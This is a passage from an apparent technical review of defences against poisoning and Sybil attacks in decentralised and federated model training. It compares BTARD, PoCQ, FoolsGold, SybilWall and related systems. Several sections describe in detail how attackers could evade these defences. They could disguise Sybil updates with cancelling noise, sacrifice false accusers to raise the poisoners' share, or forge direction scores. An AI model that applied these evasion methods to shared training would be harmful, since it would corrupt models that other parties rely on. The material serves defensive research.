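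Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia. With seven attackers among 16 machines and one validator, some attacks damaged the model considerably, but recovery took much less time than restarting training would have. In a larger test, 31 of 64 machines were malicious, and there were four validators per step. The honest machines banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the model returned to its original course after about 150. This test ran only two attacks, once each.

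All these attackers sent bad gradients. On CIFAR-10, malicious validators never accused anybody, and Gorbunov and colleagues report no test of false accusations or of ELIMINATE. The case for these two rules therefore rests on reasoning, which is strong for ACCUSE as long as everyone's computers produce the same result from the same calculation.

### What later systems took up

By 2026, volunteers were training models hundreds of times larger than ALBERT-large, but the projects described here used only parts of BTARD or none of it. Some of its own designers relied on identity checks. For *Training Transformers Together* (2022), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues spent two and a half months training an image generator with 37 outside volunteers, who had to log in through the AI platform Hugging Face. They mention that a project could use BTARD's kind of averaging instead of authentication or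 alongside it. In an earlier project, *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021), moderators kept a list of approved volunteers on a central server.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, including Gorbunov, 2023) extends the random checks to problems in which two sides have opposing objectives, as the two networks of a GAN do. Its guarantees for these checks again require all parties to draw on the same data.

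Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) use a similar check in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a system that pays participants through the Bittensor blockchain. A validator repeats part of a randomly chosen participant's training, and the participant doesn't know when this is happening. The validator accepts results that are close enough to its own. This allows for small differences between processors, but it also lets an attacker make small changes. IOTA also depends on a central coordinator, which BTARD was designed to avoid.

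In IOTA each participant holds only some of the model's layers, because large models don't fit on a single home computer. Each participant passes intermediate results to the next, which creates problems that BTARD doesn't address. If one machine sends false results, the honest machines after it will also produce strange results and may appear to be the source of the fault. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem and rejects recomputation as a solution. Repeating all the work would take up half the machines, and random checks may be too slow, because some attacks can ruin the model within a few steps.

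Their own system places trusted verifiers between the machines to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. It bans a machine after five violations, or immediately if a result is extremely far off, and cancels one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. It has to be more forgiving than BTARD because an unusual result does not prove that a machine cheated.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the same company trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on public text in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines. A single gatekeeper, the Authorizer, verified each contributor's software before letting the contributor join. Machines left 607 times during the run. If even a small part of these departures had triggered ELIMINATE, the project would have lost many honest machines. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, in which a validator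 measured how much each contribution improved the model instead of recomputing the contribution.

### Why the data must be public

ACCUSE works only if every party can read the training data, so the ten hospitals training a model on private scans couldn't use it. If one hospital accused another of sending a false gradient, the other eight couldn't repeat the calculation. The accused could clear itself by showing them its scans, but the hospitals chose federated learning to avoid sharing them. The validators' checks and the newcomers' probation fail for the same reason. ELIMINATE would still work, since it requires no evidence, but each use would remove two of the ten hospitals from the federation.

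Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a party computed its gradient correctly without revealing its data. *OPFL* (2026) notes that these proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to scale for deep networks. They also wouldn't show that the scans were genuine. PoCQ, a design for private data, separates what a party can prove from what it suspects.

Private data usually differ from one party to the next, and this makes matters worse. Gorbunov and colleagues rely here on an impossibility result that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. For any training method, there are cases in which the error stays above a constant times

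δ × ζ² / μ

where δ is the malicious share, ζ² measures how much the honest parties' gradients differ from their average, and μ measures how sharply the error rises around the best model. Training for longer doesn't help.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one parameter. The data from nine hospitals fit best when it is 0, and a tenth hospital sends gradients that pull it towards 1. The best value is the average of all ten, 0.1, if the tenth is an honest children's hospital, and 0 if it is an attacker. The other hospitals receive the same messages in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

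Secure training in this sense is sometimes possible with uneven data, so Gorbunov and colleagues' conclusion that it is impossible is slightly too strong. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that training can reach the best model if the differences in data are mild enough, or if the model has enough parameters to fit everybody's data at once. In the second case, the honest gradients become more alike towards the end of training, which makes attackers stand out.

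The clipped average also copes fairly well with uneven data. In one test, five of 25 parties copied an honest party's updates, which gave that party's digits too much weight. Krum fell to 37 per cent accuracy and the coordinate-wise median to 64, but the clipped average reached 91.5, about a point below plain averaging. Inspecting the updates could not have exposed the copies, because they were identical to honest work. BTARD would catch them because each party has its own seed, so a copied gradient would come from the wrong training examples.

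ACCUSE depends more on whether the parties can read the data than on whether the data are evenly distributed. If a project assigned a different part of a public collection to each party, the honest gradients would differ, but anyone could still recompute them. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier methods overcome uneven data when the server has the entire dataset. The impossibility result would not apply to ten hospitals with very similar patients, but they still could not settle an accusation because they cannot read one another's records.

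### What a ledger would add

BTARD shows that a group can ban members without a blockchain. Every party signs its messages, and a relay network passes them on until all honest parties have them. If a party signs two contradictory messages for the same step, anyone who has both can use them to prove to the others that it broke the rules. All parties apply the same rules to the same messages, so each can update its own list of members without a vote. Newcomers' records are stored across the parties' machines, with signatures and expiry times that prevent anyone from passing off an old record as the current one.

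The weak point is timing, because the parties process accusations at the end of each step, while the relay network is only expected to deliver each message eventually. An attacker could send an ELIMINATE message so late that only half the parties receive it in time, and they might then disagree about who is still a member. Gorbunov and colleagues don't discuss this case. A ledger would resolve the disagreement by establishing which messages count for each step. It would also give newcomers a complete history to check, and it could hold deposits, so that a party that abused ELIMINATE would lose money as well as its place in the group.

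A ledger could not easily take over the recomputation. *Verde* (2025) describes a referee that settles disputes about machine-learning calculations, and software that makes the results identical on different machines. Running the referee as a smart contract remains future work, partly because Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that training requires.

If the parties ran the ledger themselves, the system could even become less robust. BTARD's rules can withstand seven attackers among 16 parties because they assume that honest messages arrive before the time limit. A ledger that uses Castro and Liskov's protocol doesn't need this assumption to keep its record consistent, but with 16 nodes it tolerates only five faulty ones, so seven attackers could stop it by staying silent.

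## PoCQ: separating proof from suspicion

Recomputing a hospital's gradient would expose its scans, but other parts of its conduct leave evidence that anyone can check. If it submits the same update twice, the two hashes match. If it votes against an update for being too large, anyone can compare the vote with the recorded size. Abed, Sabar and colleagues (2026) use such evidence in *PoCQ* (Proof of Contribution Quality), which ejects a party for a proven violation but only suspends it for a limited time if its updates merely look wrong to the validators.

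### One round

PoCQ runs without a central server. After training, each party publishes a commitment that fixes the hash of its update and the size of each network layer. It then reveals the update to its validators. As in DICE, committing first keeps a party from copying another party's update.

The hash of the previous block determines who validates whom. A party therefore can't choose friendly validators, and everyone else can work out who should have voted. In principle, whoever writes a block could try several versions and publish the one whose hash gives the assignment they prefer, a weakness that BTARD's joint draw doesn't have.

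The validators compare the new update with the median of the updates they already hold. For each layer they check the size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Testing the layers separately matters because a large change to a small layer hardly affects the size of the whole update. Suppose an update has two layers, with sizes 10 and 1. If an attacker makes the small layer four times as large, the whole update grows by only 7 per cent.

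An attacker can also reverse an update without changing its size at all, so the validators test its direction too. The usual measure is the cosine similarity:

cosine = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here x is the update, y is the reference, x · y is the sum of the products of their entries, and ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are their sizes. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An update of (3, 4) and a reference of (4, 3) both have size 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the party sends (−3, −4) instead, the update's size is still 5, but the cosine is −0.96.

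Each validator signs its vote and publishes it with the numbers it is based on. The two tests take a validator 125 milliseconds per round, and the whole protocol adds about 8 per cent overhead to a training round. VBFL's validators, by contrast, have to train their own models before they can judge anyone else's.

### Ejection for proof, suspension for suspicion

PoCQ ejects a party for any of five violations that anyone can prove from the record, including replaying an old update, copying another party's update, and casting a vote that contradicts the published numbers. As with BTARD's ACCUSE rule, the number of parties that complain doesn't matter, but PoCQ doesn't require anyone to reveal training data.

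PoCQ suspends a participant for five rounds if its update merely looks abnormal, and for 10, 20 and then 40 rounds if it happens again.

Suspension can do little for an honest party with unusual data. In the worst case, the children's hospital fails the test in round 1 and every time it returns, so it takes part only in rounds 1, 7, 18 and 39 of a 50-round run. For that hospital, missing the other 46 rounds is hardly different from ejection. Suspension helps more if a party fails the test only occasionally, or if the project runs long enough for the model or the other members' data to change.

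An earlier version of PoCQ didn't make the distinction. It permanently banned any party whose reputation fell below 0.1, whatever the reason. Everyone started at 0.5, and after each round the reputation changed as follows:

new reputation = 0.8 × old reputation + 0.2 × verdict

The verdict ranged from −1, if all the validators rejected the party's update, to +1, if they all accepted it. The system then applied the same formula to the party's conduct as a validator, with a verdict of −1 if it had voted against the majority. Suppose an honest party's update passed unanimously, raising its reputation from 0.5 to 0.6. One dissenting vote would then lower it to 0.28, even if the dissenter was right and the majority wrong. In the current version, the system judges whether a validator has lied by its own signed numbers, not by its peers' opinion.

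The earlier version also looked much better at catching attackers. Across nine tests, it banned all 36 attackers in the sixth round, the first in which it could ban anyone. But these attackers added random noise with a variance of 1 to every parameter. In a network with more than half a million parameters, that noise has a norm of over 700, far larger than an ordinary update and easy to spot. Even so, the system banned nine of the 144 honest parties.

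### What a challenge reveals

A party can challenge a vote it doubts. Anyone can settle a dispute about size, because the layer sizes and committee assignments are public. A dispute about direction is harder to settle, because the cosine depends on the full updates. The validator has to disclose updates it holds so that others can check them against the commitments and repeat the calculation.

Some of those updates belong to parties uninvolved in the dispute, and disclosure exposes them to gradient inversion attacks, which search for training data that would have produced a given update. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) describes how such attacks can reconstruct medical images. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cites successful reconstructions of high-resolution images, and of data from updates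 that cover several passes of training, but stresses that showing the most an attack can achieve does not show that it is practical. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attackers can now also exploit leakage that accumulates over many rounds. A hospital whose updates are disclosed in several disputes may therefore reveal more about its data than any single disclosure suggests.

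How much a challenge adds to this risk depends on who sees the updates. Among members, the added risk may be fairly small, since validators already see other parties' updates. If a committee of five judges each update in a group of 20, every party sees about 13 of the 50 updates that any other party sends during a 50-round run (50 × 5/19). Disclosure to outsiders would be much worse and could not be undone.

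A curious party might also raise challenges just to see other people's updates. A charge for failed challenges, like the deposit that FPPDL requires for complaints about delivery, would make this expensive but would not compensate the bystanders whose updates had become public.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) avoids such disclosures with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each party publishes commitments to its update. A central aggregator computes the cosine similarity between each update and the sum of all updates, leaves out those that fall below a threshold, and averages the rest. It then publishes proofs that it followed these steps correctly. At the scale tested, producing and checking the proofs took minutes, and accuracy under attack fell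 by less than 4 per cent on average.

However, the aggregator sees every update in full, so ten hospitals that adopted this system would still have to trust it with their updates, even though they would no longer have to trust its arithmetic.

The proofs also hide which parties the aggregator has excluded and how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that this deprives attackers of feedback they could use to stay just inside the threshold. PoCQ gives attackers plenty of this feedback because it publishes the numbers behind each vote. But a party in PoCQ can also see the verdict against it, and so can contest it. In the other system, the children's hospital could not tell from the public record that the aggregator was ignoring its updates.

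### Wrongful exclusions under uneven data

The main tests of PoCQ used 20 parties, four of them malicious, and lasted 50 rounds. The parties trained on PathMNIST, a collection of small colon tissue images in nine classes. Abed and colleagues ran five poisoning attacks, one per run, so the system had 80 chances to exclude an honest party (16 per run) and 20 to exclude an attacker.

They compared PoCQ with VBFL and with LBFL, another blockchain design that uses a validation committee. LBFL's validators train a submitted model for one pass over their own data. The worker's score also depends on how much data and how many training passes it reports, which nobody can easily check.

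These were the results under uneven data. The last column follows from the other two, and shows what share of the remaining parties were attackers, compared with 20 per cent at the start:

| System | Honest parties excluded, of 80 | Attackers excluded, of 20 | Attackers among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 4 (5%) | 8 (40%) | 14% |
| VBFL | 25 (31%) | 12 (60%) | 13% |
| LBFL | 42 (53%) | 12 (60%) | 17% |

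PoCQ wrongly excluded far fewer honest parties than the other methods, but it missed 12 of the 20 attackers, while the others missed eight each. VBFL excluded four more attackers than PoCQ but also 21 more honest parties, so attackers made up almost the same share of the remaining group. LBFL excluded more than half of the honest parties, so the attackers it missed had more influence than those PoCQ missed.

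PoCQ's low number of wrongful exclusions is encouraging, but the test was small. The 80 opportunities probably involved the same 16 parties in each of five runs, so all four exclusions might concern a single party. A rate of 5 per cent is good for the members as a whole, but being suspended in four runs out of five would be a very bad result for a single hospital.

Abed and colleagues also adjusted the settings of the rival systems for these tests. Some adjustment was unavoidable, since VBFL's original threshold of 0.08 came from experiments in which all parties held similar data. But different settings could change the balance between missed attackers and wrongful exclusions, so the figures for VBFL and LBFL apply to the versions tested here. Designers also usually know how to tune their own system better than someone else's.

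Abed and colleagues conclude that PoCQ did best overall on accuracy among the blockchain designs, but they do not extend this conclusion to the robust aggregation rules they also tested. Those rules had an advantage because they could compare the updates of all 20 parties at once, whereas a PoCQ committee sees only some of them. A federation that cares only about the accuracy of its model, and trusts somebody to apply a robust rule, therefore has no clear reason in these results to prefer PoCQ. PoCQ removes the need for that trust and keeps a public record of the reason for each exclusion.

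*Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) reports far fewer false alarms for a system that also screens updates by size and direction. An update passes the size test if its size is within three standard deviations of the average for recently accepted updates. In a private audit, each party then runs every new model on its own held-out examples, measures how far the outputs differ from those of its previous model, and discards the outliers. In tests on handwritten digits with 15 parties, two of them malicious and one resending old updates, the system detected about 96 per cent of bad updates and wrongly flagged about 0.35 per cent of good ones.

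This figure counts single updates, whereas PoCQ's counts parties over a whole run. If false alarms occurred at random, a rate of 0.35 per cent would give an honest party a 16 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 50 rounds. Unlike PoCQ's votes, the private audit prevents an attacker from tailoring its update to the test examples, because the attacker has never seen them. But nobody else can check the audit's verdict, as they can with PoCQ's votes. The lack of outside checks matters less in Taherpour and Wang's system, where each party uses the audit only to decide what goes into its own model.

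### False accusers

In another set of tests, some validators made false accusations (bad-mouthing), by voting "invalid" against honest updates. PoCQ removed every one of them:

| False accusers among 20 parties | Accusers removed | Honest parties removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.59% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |

Being numerous didn't protect the accusers, because each had signed a vote that didn't match the public record. Losing nine of the 20 parties and their data reduced the model's performance by less than two percentage points.

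These accusers only voted "invalid", though, and Abed and colleagues report no test in which accusers also forged the direction score. Anyone can repeat the size test, so a false claim about size is easy to refute. A more careful liar would accept the size and publish an invented cosine as the direction score. Refuting that would require a challenge and disclosing updates, which would weaken privacy.

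A forged cosine might not look suspicious, because honest updates in the tests had a cosine of only 0.226 and a slightly lower value would seem plausible. Suppose that five validators with equal votes judge each update, and that nine of an honest party's 19 possible validators are forgers. The forgers would have a majority on the party's committee in 44 per cent of rounds, compared with 15 per cent if there were six of them and 1 per cent if there were three. They could get the party suspended repeatedly but not ejected, because an abnormal direction is not one of the provable violations. The tests therefore support PoCQ's defence against false claims about size, but don't show how well it would cope with false claims about direction.

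The result with nine accusers also assumes that the ledger keeps working. If the same 20 parties ran a 3f + 1 ledger, it would tolerate only six faulty nodes. Taherpour and Wang stay within this limit in their simulations, assigning at most ⌊(N − 1)/3⌋ of N nodes to the Byzantine group. Nine dishonest nodes could stop such a ledger by staying silent, and the proof of their false votes would never be recorded.

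Taherpour and Wang separate a party's conduct in training from its conduct in running the ledger. Their lazy parties resend old updates but otherwise follow the protocol. The nine accusers in the PoCQ tests likewise seem to have lied in their votes but done nothing to disrupt the ledger. A coalition trying to avoid ejection would have good reason to lie in its votes and disrupt the ledger too.

### When removals help the attackers

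Another test combined six false accusers with four parties using the Fang attack, which tailors poisoned updates to get past robust aggregation. PoCQ again removed all six accusers, but it also suspended four honest parties and left all four poisoners in.

This left ten active parties, four of them poisoners. The poisoners' share had been 20 per cent at the start. Removing the accusers raised it to 29 per cent (4 of 14), and suspending the honest parties raised it to 40 per cent. Accuracy fell to 67.72 per cent, almost ten points below the result without attackers.

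The accusers deserved ejection, but they had probably been sending honest updates, which diluted the poisoned ones. A coalition of attackers could exploit this by sacrificing the members that cast false votes to increase the influence of those that send poisoned updates, though six of the ten attackers would permanently lose their places. The plan would work only because PoCQ is much better at proving that a vote is false than at detecting a carefully poisoned update.

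A federation might therefore want to stop or slow down training when its active membership shrinks quickly, even if each exclusion seems justified.

### Poison that looks more typical than honest work

PoCQ also struggles with LIE, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) and the subtlest of those used against BTARD. In PoCQ's direction test, LIE's poisoned updates looked much more typical than honest ones, with a cosine of 0.692 compared with 0.226.

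For example, suppose three honest parties with different data send (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0), and the validators use their median, (1, 0), as the reference. The first two updates each have a cosine similarity of 0.32 to the reference, while an attacker that sends (1, 1) scores 0.71. If the validators raised the threshold to catch the attacker, they would exclude two of the three honest parties first.

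The honest updates vary in different directions, so much of the variation cancels out in the average. The attackers all push the same way, and can do so in every round. Testing each update on its own misses this pattern. Abed and colleagues suggest that future versions could check whether a party's updates are consistent over time. This might help, but an attacker's updates can be consistent too.

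They accept the misses for now, arguing that with four attackers among 20 parties, this kind of poison does less harm than rejecting honest updates would. The comparison with VBFL and LBFL gives this view some support. They add that the margin narrows as the attackers' share grows. In the mixed test, where the poisoners' share doubled, the damage was considerable. The argument covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not those that plant a hidden behaviour.

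Free-riders pose a milder version of the same problem. In the tests, PoCQ removed all four free-riders that resent an old update unchanged and all four that copied another party's update, because the hashes of those updates were already on the ledger. When free-riders slightly altered their old updates, the hashes changed, and PoCQ caught only two of the four. It caught none of the four that slightly altered a neighbour's current update.

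The altered copies hardly affected accuracy, which was 77.20 per cent. But the copier still gets the model without contributing, and the copied party's data count twice. Commitments should make this difficult, because a copier needs the other party's update before it publishes its own hash. In a real federation, it would probably need an accomplice to share the update early. A parent company that entered two subsidiaries as separate parties could easily arrange this and train only once.

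### How close to one half

Abed and colleagues also increased the number of attackers. In sign flipping, attackers reverse the direction of their updates to drive the model away from a good solution. The direction test catches this easily when there are only a few attackers, but PoCQ collapsed once attackers made up somewhere between eight and ten of the 20 parties.

The collapse comes from the reference, which is the median of the updates that a committee holds. All the attackers send updates that point in roughly the same wrong direction. Once these updates are the majority, the median points that way too, and the honest updates appear reversed. PoCQ then suspends honest parties, which makes an attacking majority more likely in the next round. Larger committees don't help, because they draw on the same population.

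None of the other systems compared worked beyond this point, including the robust aggregation rules that had access to every update. Abed and colleagues conclude that PoCQ works as long as attackers make up less than half of the parties. To tolerate more attackers, a system would need a reference that a majority of parties can't alter. FLTrust, for example, uses a clean dataset kept on a trusted server, but PoCQ was meant to work without a trusted server.

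A limit of one half is probably too optimistic when data are very uneven. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved this for training methods in general. They describe the differences between honest parties by two numbers, G and B:

average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean ≤ G² + B² × (size of the mean gradient)²

G covers differences that remain even when the model is at its best. B covers differences that grow with the size of the average gradient, which is usually large early in training. No method can guarantee a good model unless the attackers' share stays below

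1 / (2 + B²)

If B is zero, this gives the familiar limit of one half. If B² is 2, the limit is one quarter, so a group of 20 could tolerate four attackers but not five. Even below the limit, the guaranteed accuracy gets worse. With f attackers among n parties, the unavoidable error in the hardest cases is proportional to

f × G² / (n − (2 + B²) × f)

With four attackers among 20 parties, the fraction multiplying G² is 4/12 if B is zero and 4/4 if B² is 2. The error is three times as large in the second case.

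In an experiment with ten honest parties and between one and nine attackers, Allouah and colleagues gave each party handwritten examples of only one digit. The attackers flipped the signs of their updates. All four robust rules tested, including Krum and the median, consistently failed once the attackers' share exceeded one quarter. PoCQ lasted until at least eight of 20 parties were malicious, perhaps because its parties' data were less uneven. Ten hospitals with very different patients would be unwise to rely on a limit of one half. They also have no simple way to measure B in advance, since an attacker can misreport its gradients and the hospitals don't know which parties are honest.

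## Sybil attacks: when one party votes many times

Limits on the share of malicious parties, such as one half or one quarter, protect a federation only if every party is a separate actor. A company that joins under 21 names appears on the ledger as 21 parties, each with a valid signature. Such extra identities are called Sybils, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

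### Douceur's argument

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that a large network can't stop one party from posing as many unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different actor. His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can forge a signature. Even so, a computer sees only the messages that strangers send it, so without an authority it can rely only on its own tests or on what other strangers tell it.

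Two identities can prove they are separate only by doing something one actor couldn't do alone. For example, the tester can send each a different puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but almost none to check, and set a time limit. This test measures only computing power, so an attacker with ρ times the power of the weakest member it must admit can present ρ identities. If a hospital with one ordinary server must be able to pass, an attacker with 21 such servers can pass as 21 hospitals.

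The tester must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise one server can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a different name, and so present any number of identities.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the network accepts anyone for whom q members vouch, q attackers can vouch for as many false identities as they like. Even a single attacker with one weak machine can obtain several identities if the members test newcomers at different times. With 20 honest members and q = 4, it can present a different identity to each group of four, and the network will accept all five.

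Douceur concludes that a network can keep out Sybil identities without an authority only if its members have nearly equal resources, the whole network tests identities at the same time, and more members vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers. He considers this unrealistic for large networks. Ten hospitals could perhaps meet these conditions, but it would be easier for them to check each other's identities directly.

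### The price of a majority

Suppose an attacker joins 20 honest parties under several names, in a federation that ejects members by majority report:

| Attacker's identities | Total members | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | Stop a 3f + 1 ledger by staying silent, if every member runs a node |
| 20 | 40 | Prevent the ejection of any of its identities |
| 21 | 41 | Eject anyone at will |

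An attacker can therefore control the vote for 21 times the price of one identity. The honest parties paid for 20 identities in total, so the attacker has to spend only slightly more than they did. If three honest parties already want to report an unusual member, the attacker needs only 15 identities to eject it.

In FPPDL an attacker might even profit from creating identities, because each new one comes with its own starting balance of tokens. Extra identities also bring the attacker more sales. If all members have equal credibility, an honest buyer places 5 per cent of its orders with an attacker that has one identity among 21 members, and 52.5 per cent with an attacker that has 21 among 41. The attacker can compute one update, alter it slightly for each identity and sell it 21 times.

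### What an identity costs

A consortium can make Sybil attacks harder by approving each member. It can check company registers and visit premises, which makes it harder to register an invented hospital. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes such certification as the most common solution, but points out that Douceur offers no method for checking that an entity has only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, and also has to find and revoke stolen identities. The approval process may exclude small clinics that can't afford the paperwork, or rivals the founders don't want to help. An attacker with money can still set up subsidiaries or buy existing members. A hospital chain that owns six of a consortium's ten hospitals has a majority without falsifying any documents, so the consortium would have to count owners instead of legal entities.

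A deposit keeps out anyone who can't spare the money. At 100 tokens per identity, an attacker needs 2,100 tokens to hold 21 of 41 votes, but it gets them back when it leaves. If tokens could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, tying up 2,100 of them for a month costs about nine tokens in lost interest. Slashing, which confiscates the deposits of members who misbehave, would make the attack more expensive, but if members decide by majority vote who has misbehaved, an attacker with a majority can block the penalty.

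A nonrefundable fee avoids this problem, but it is hard to set when some members are much richer than others. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives an example in which money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Membership is worth 10 units to everyone, and cheating once brings one extra unit. A fee of 1 is enough to stop a poor member from cheating and rejoining under a new name, but stopping a rich member takes a fee of 100, which no poor member would pay.

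Members can also require newcomers to do computing work before admitting them, as BTARD does with its probation. This keeps out people with slow machines or little time, but an attacker can rent the machines it needs. If probation takes 11 hours and a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, 21 identities cost $462. BTARD at least keeps checking members after it admits them, so the attacker has to keep paying for all 21 machines. If the checks stopped at admission, one machine could complete the 21 probations one after another. Hospitals with private scans can't recompute a newcomer's work, so they would have to use puzzles that contribute nothing to the model.

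The fourth possibility is to require proof that each member is a distinct person. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) includes the "pseudonym party", a physical gathering, in its list of proposals. Having everyone attend at the same time satisfies Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, because nobody can appear twice. However, such gatherings exclude people who can't travel.

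Friedman and Resnick describe a way to combine uniqueness with privacy. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and then signs a pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. It signs only one pseudonym per person for each community. Other members can verify the signature, but neither they nor the intermediary can tell whose pseudonym it is. The intermediary is again a central authority, although it learns less.

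An attacker can pay other people to register and hand over their pseudonyms. The method is also unsuited to a federation of organisations because it counts people rather than organisations, so a company with 21 willing employees could honestly obtain 21 proofs.

### Votes by stake

A federation can also give each party votes in proportion to its tokens. Splitting tokens across accounts then gains nothing, because 100 tokens carry the same weight in one account as in 21. But if 20 honest parties hold 10 tokens each, a party with 201 tokens has a majority and can eject any of them. With one vote per member and a deposit of 10 tokens, it would have needed 21 accounts, and so 210 tokens. A party can therefore buy a majority under either scheme, but weighting by stake lets it do so without false names.

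*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) defines a rule as Sybil-proof if a player can never do better with several identities than with one. Voting in proportion to stake passes this test, but rules meant to limit the influence of large holders may not. For example, if votes equal the square root of stake, a holder of 100 tokens gets 10 votes with one account but 20 by splitting the tokens equally among four.

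### FoolsGold: looking for copies

Neither prices nor stakes depend on how members behave in training. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) use that behaviour to detect Sybils. They first tested how much harm a few Sybils can do. Ten honest parties each held images of a different handwritten digit, and the attacker held 1s labelled as 7s. The attacker made the shared model read 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s with one identity and 96.2 per cent with two.

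Two identities among 12 are far from a majority, but only one honest party had any 1s, and the attacker outweighed it two to one. When data are uneven, an attacker can take over part of the model with far fewer identities than a majority.

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, assumes that Sybils with a common aim send more similar updates than honest parties do. It needs an honest server that sees every update. The server adds up each party's updates over time, because single updates vary a good deal by chance, and compares the sums by cosine similarity. A party's raw weight is

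w = 1 − (its highest similarity to any other party)

The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and then calculates

final weight = ln(w / (1 − w)) + 0.5

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A party with a rescaled weight under about 0.38 loses all influence, and one above about 0.62 keeps all of it. Without this step, many Sybils with a small weight each could still add up to a large influence.

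In one test with 990 Sybils and ten honest parties, FoolsGold effectively prevented the attack. Multi-Krum failed once more than a third of the parties were Sybils, even though Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of attackers. They also varied how much the data overlapped among ten honest parties and among five Sybils. Against FoolsGold, the attack succeeded on less than 1 per cent of its targets in every case, for both handwritten digits and photographs of faces.

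FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker because it flags parties that are alike, whereas Krum and PoCQ flag parties that are unlike the others. A lone poisoner would therefore keep its full weight under FoolsGold, and so would the only children's hospital in a federation. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, and in their test the combination stopped both single-attacker and sybil attacks. But Multi-Krum could also flag the children's hospital for being unlike the others.

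### Honest twins and disguised copies

Suppose the federation has two children's hospitals, whose summed updates have a similarity of 0.9, while every other hospital's highest similarity is 0.2. The children's hospitals each get a raw weight of 0.1 and the others get 0.8, which become 0.125 and 1 after rescaling. Both children's hospitals get a final weight of zero.

FoolsGold has a "pardoning" step for honest parties that happen to resemble a Sybil. If a hospital has a similarity of 0.6 to a Sybil, and the Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the server multiplies the 0.6 by 0.6/0.95. This lowers it to 0.38, so the hospital keeps its full weight. Pardoning does not help two honest parties that are each other's closest match.

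Fung and colleagues found that random variation in training usually makes honest parties' updates differ, even when their data come from the same source. In a test on network traffic, however, FoolsGold mistook an honest party for a lone attacker's accomplice and penalised it.

On a ledger where members can read each other's updates, an attacker could probably cause such errors on purpose by resending a hospital's updates one round late, with small changes. The sums of the two parties' updates would be nearly identical, so FoolsGold would give both parties little or no weight. Fung and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers can't see individual updates. PoCQ's trouble with slightly altered copies suggests that checking for exact copies would be a poor safeguard.

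An attacker can also make its Sybils look different from one another. If the poisoned update is (1, 0), one Sybil can send (1, 3) and another (1, −3). These updates have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem to come from two hospitals with very different patients, but their sum is (2, 0), the same as if both Sybils had sent (1, 0).

The noise works best if the attacker hides it in parameters that hardly affect the model. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the important parameters. In Fung and colleagues' test on digits, the attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters and failed when it compared fewer than 10 per cent of them. At 1 per cent, honest parties began to look like colluders too, and accuracy fell.

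A more patient attacker measures how similar its Sybils look, sending poisoned updates only when the similarity is below a chosen limit and noise at other times. In a test with two Sybils, FoolsGold caught the attack if the limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01 the attack could get through, but it needed at least ten Sybils for every honest party whose data opposed it. With plain averaging, the attacker only needs to outnumber those parties. FoolsGold therefore raises the number of identities such an attacker needs, which is useful when identities are hard to obtain but much less so when anyone can create them at will.

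FPPDL couldn't use this defence without changes, because its buyers see only sums. In FDPDDL, the added noise may hide some of the similarity.

### SybilWall: comparing without a server

Some networks have no server, and each party averages its model with those of a few neighbours. A careful attacker gives each honest party only one Sybil neighbour, so that none of them can directly compare two Sybils' models. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) extends FoolsGold to this case with a system called SybilWall.

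In each round, a party sends each neighbour its own model history and one belonging to another party. It picks the second at random, favouring histories that have made fewer hops. With the setting used in the tests, a history that has made one hop is about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one that has made two. Each party signs its own history, so a Sybil can't alter it when passing it on. The recipient includes these histories in the similarity comparison but averages only its direct neighbours' models with its own, which always gets full weight.

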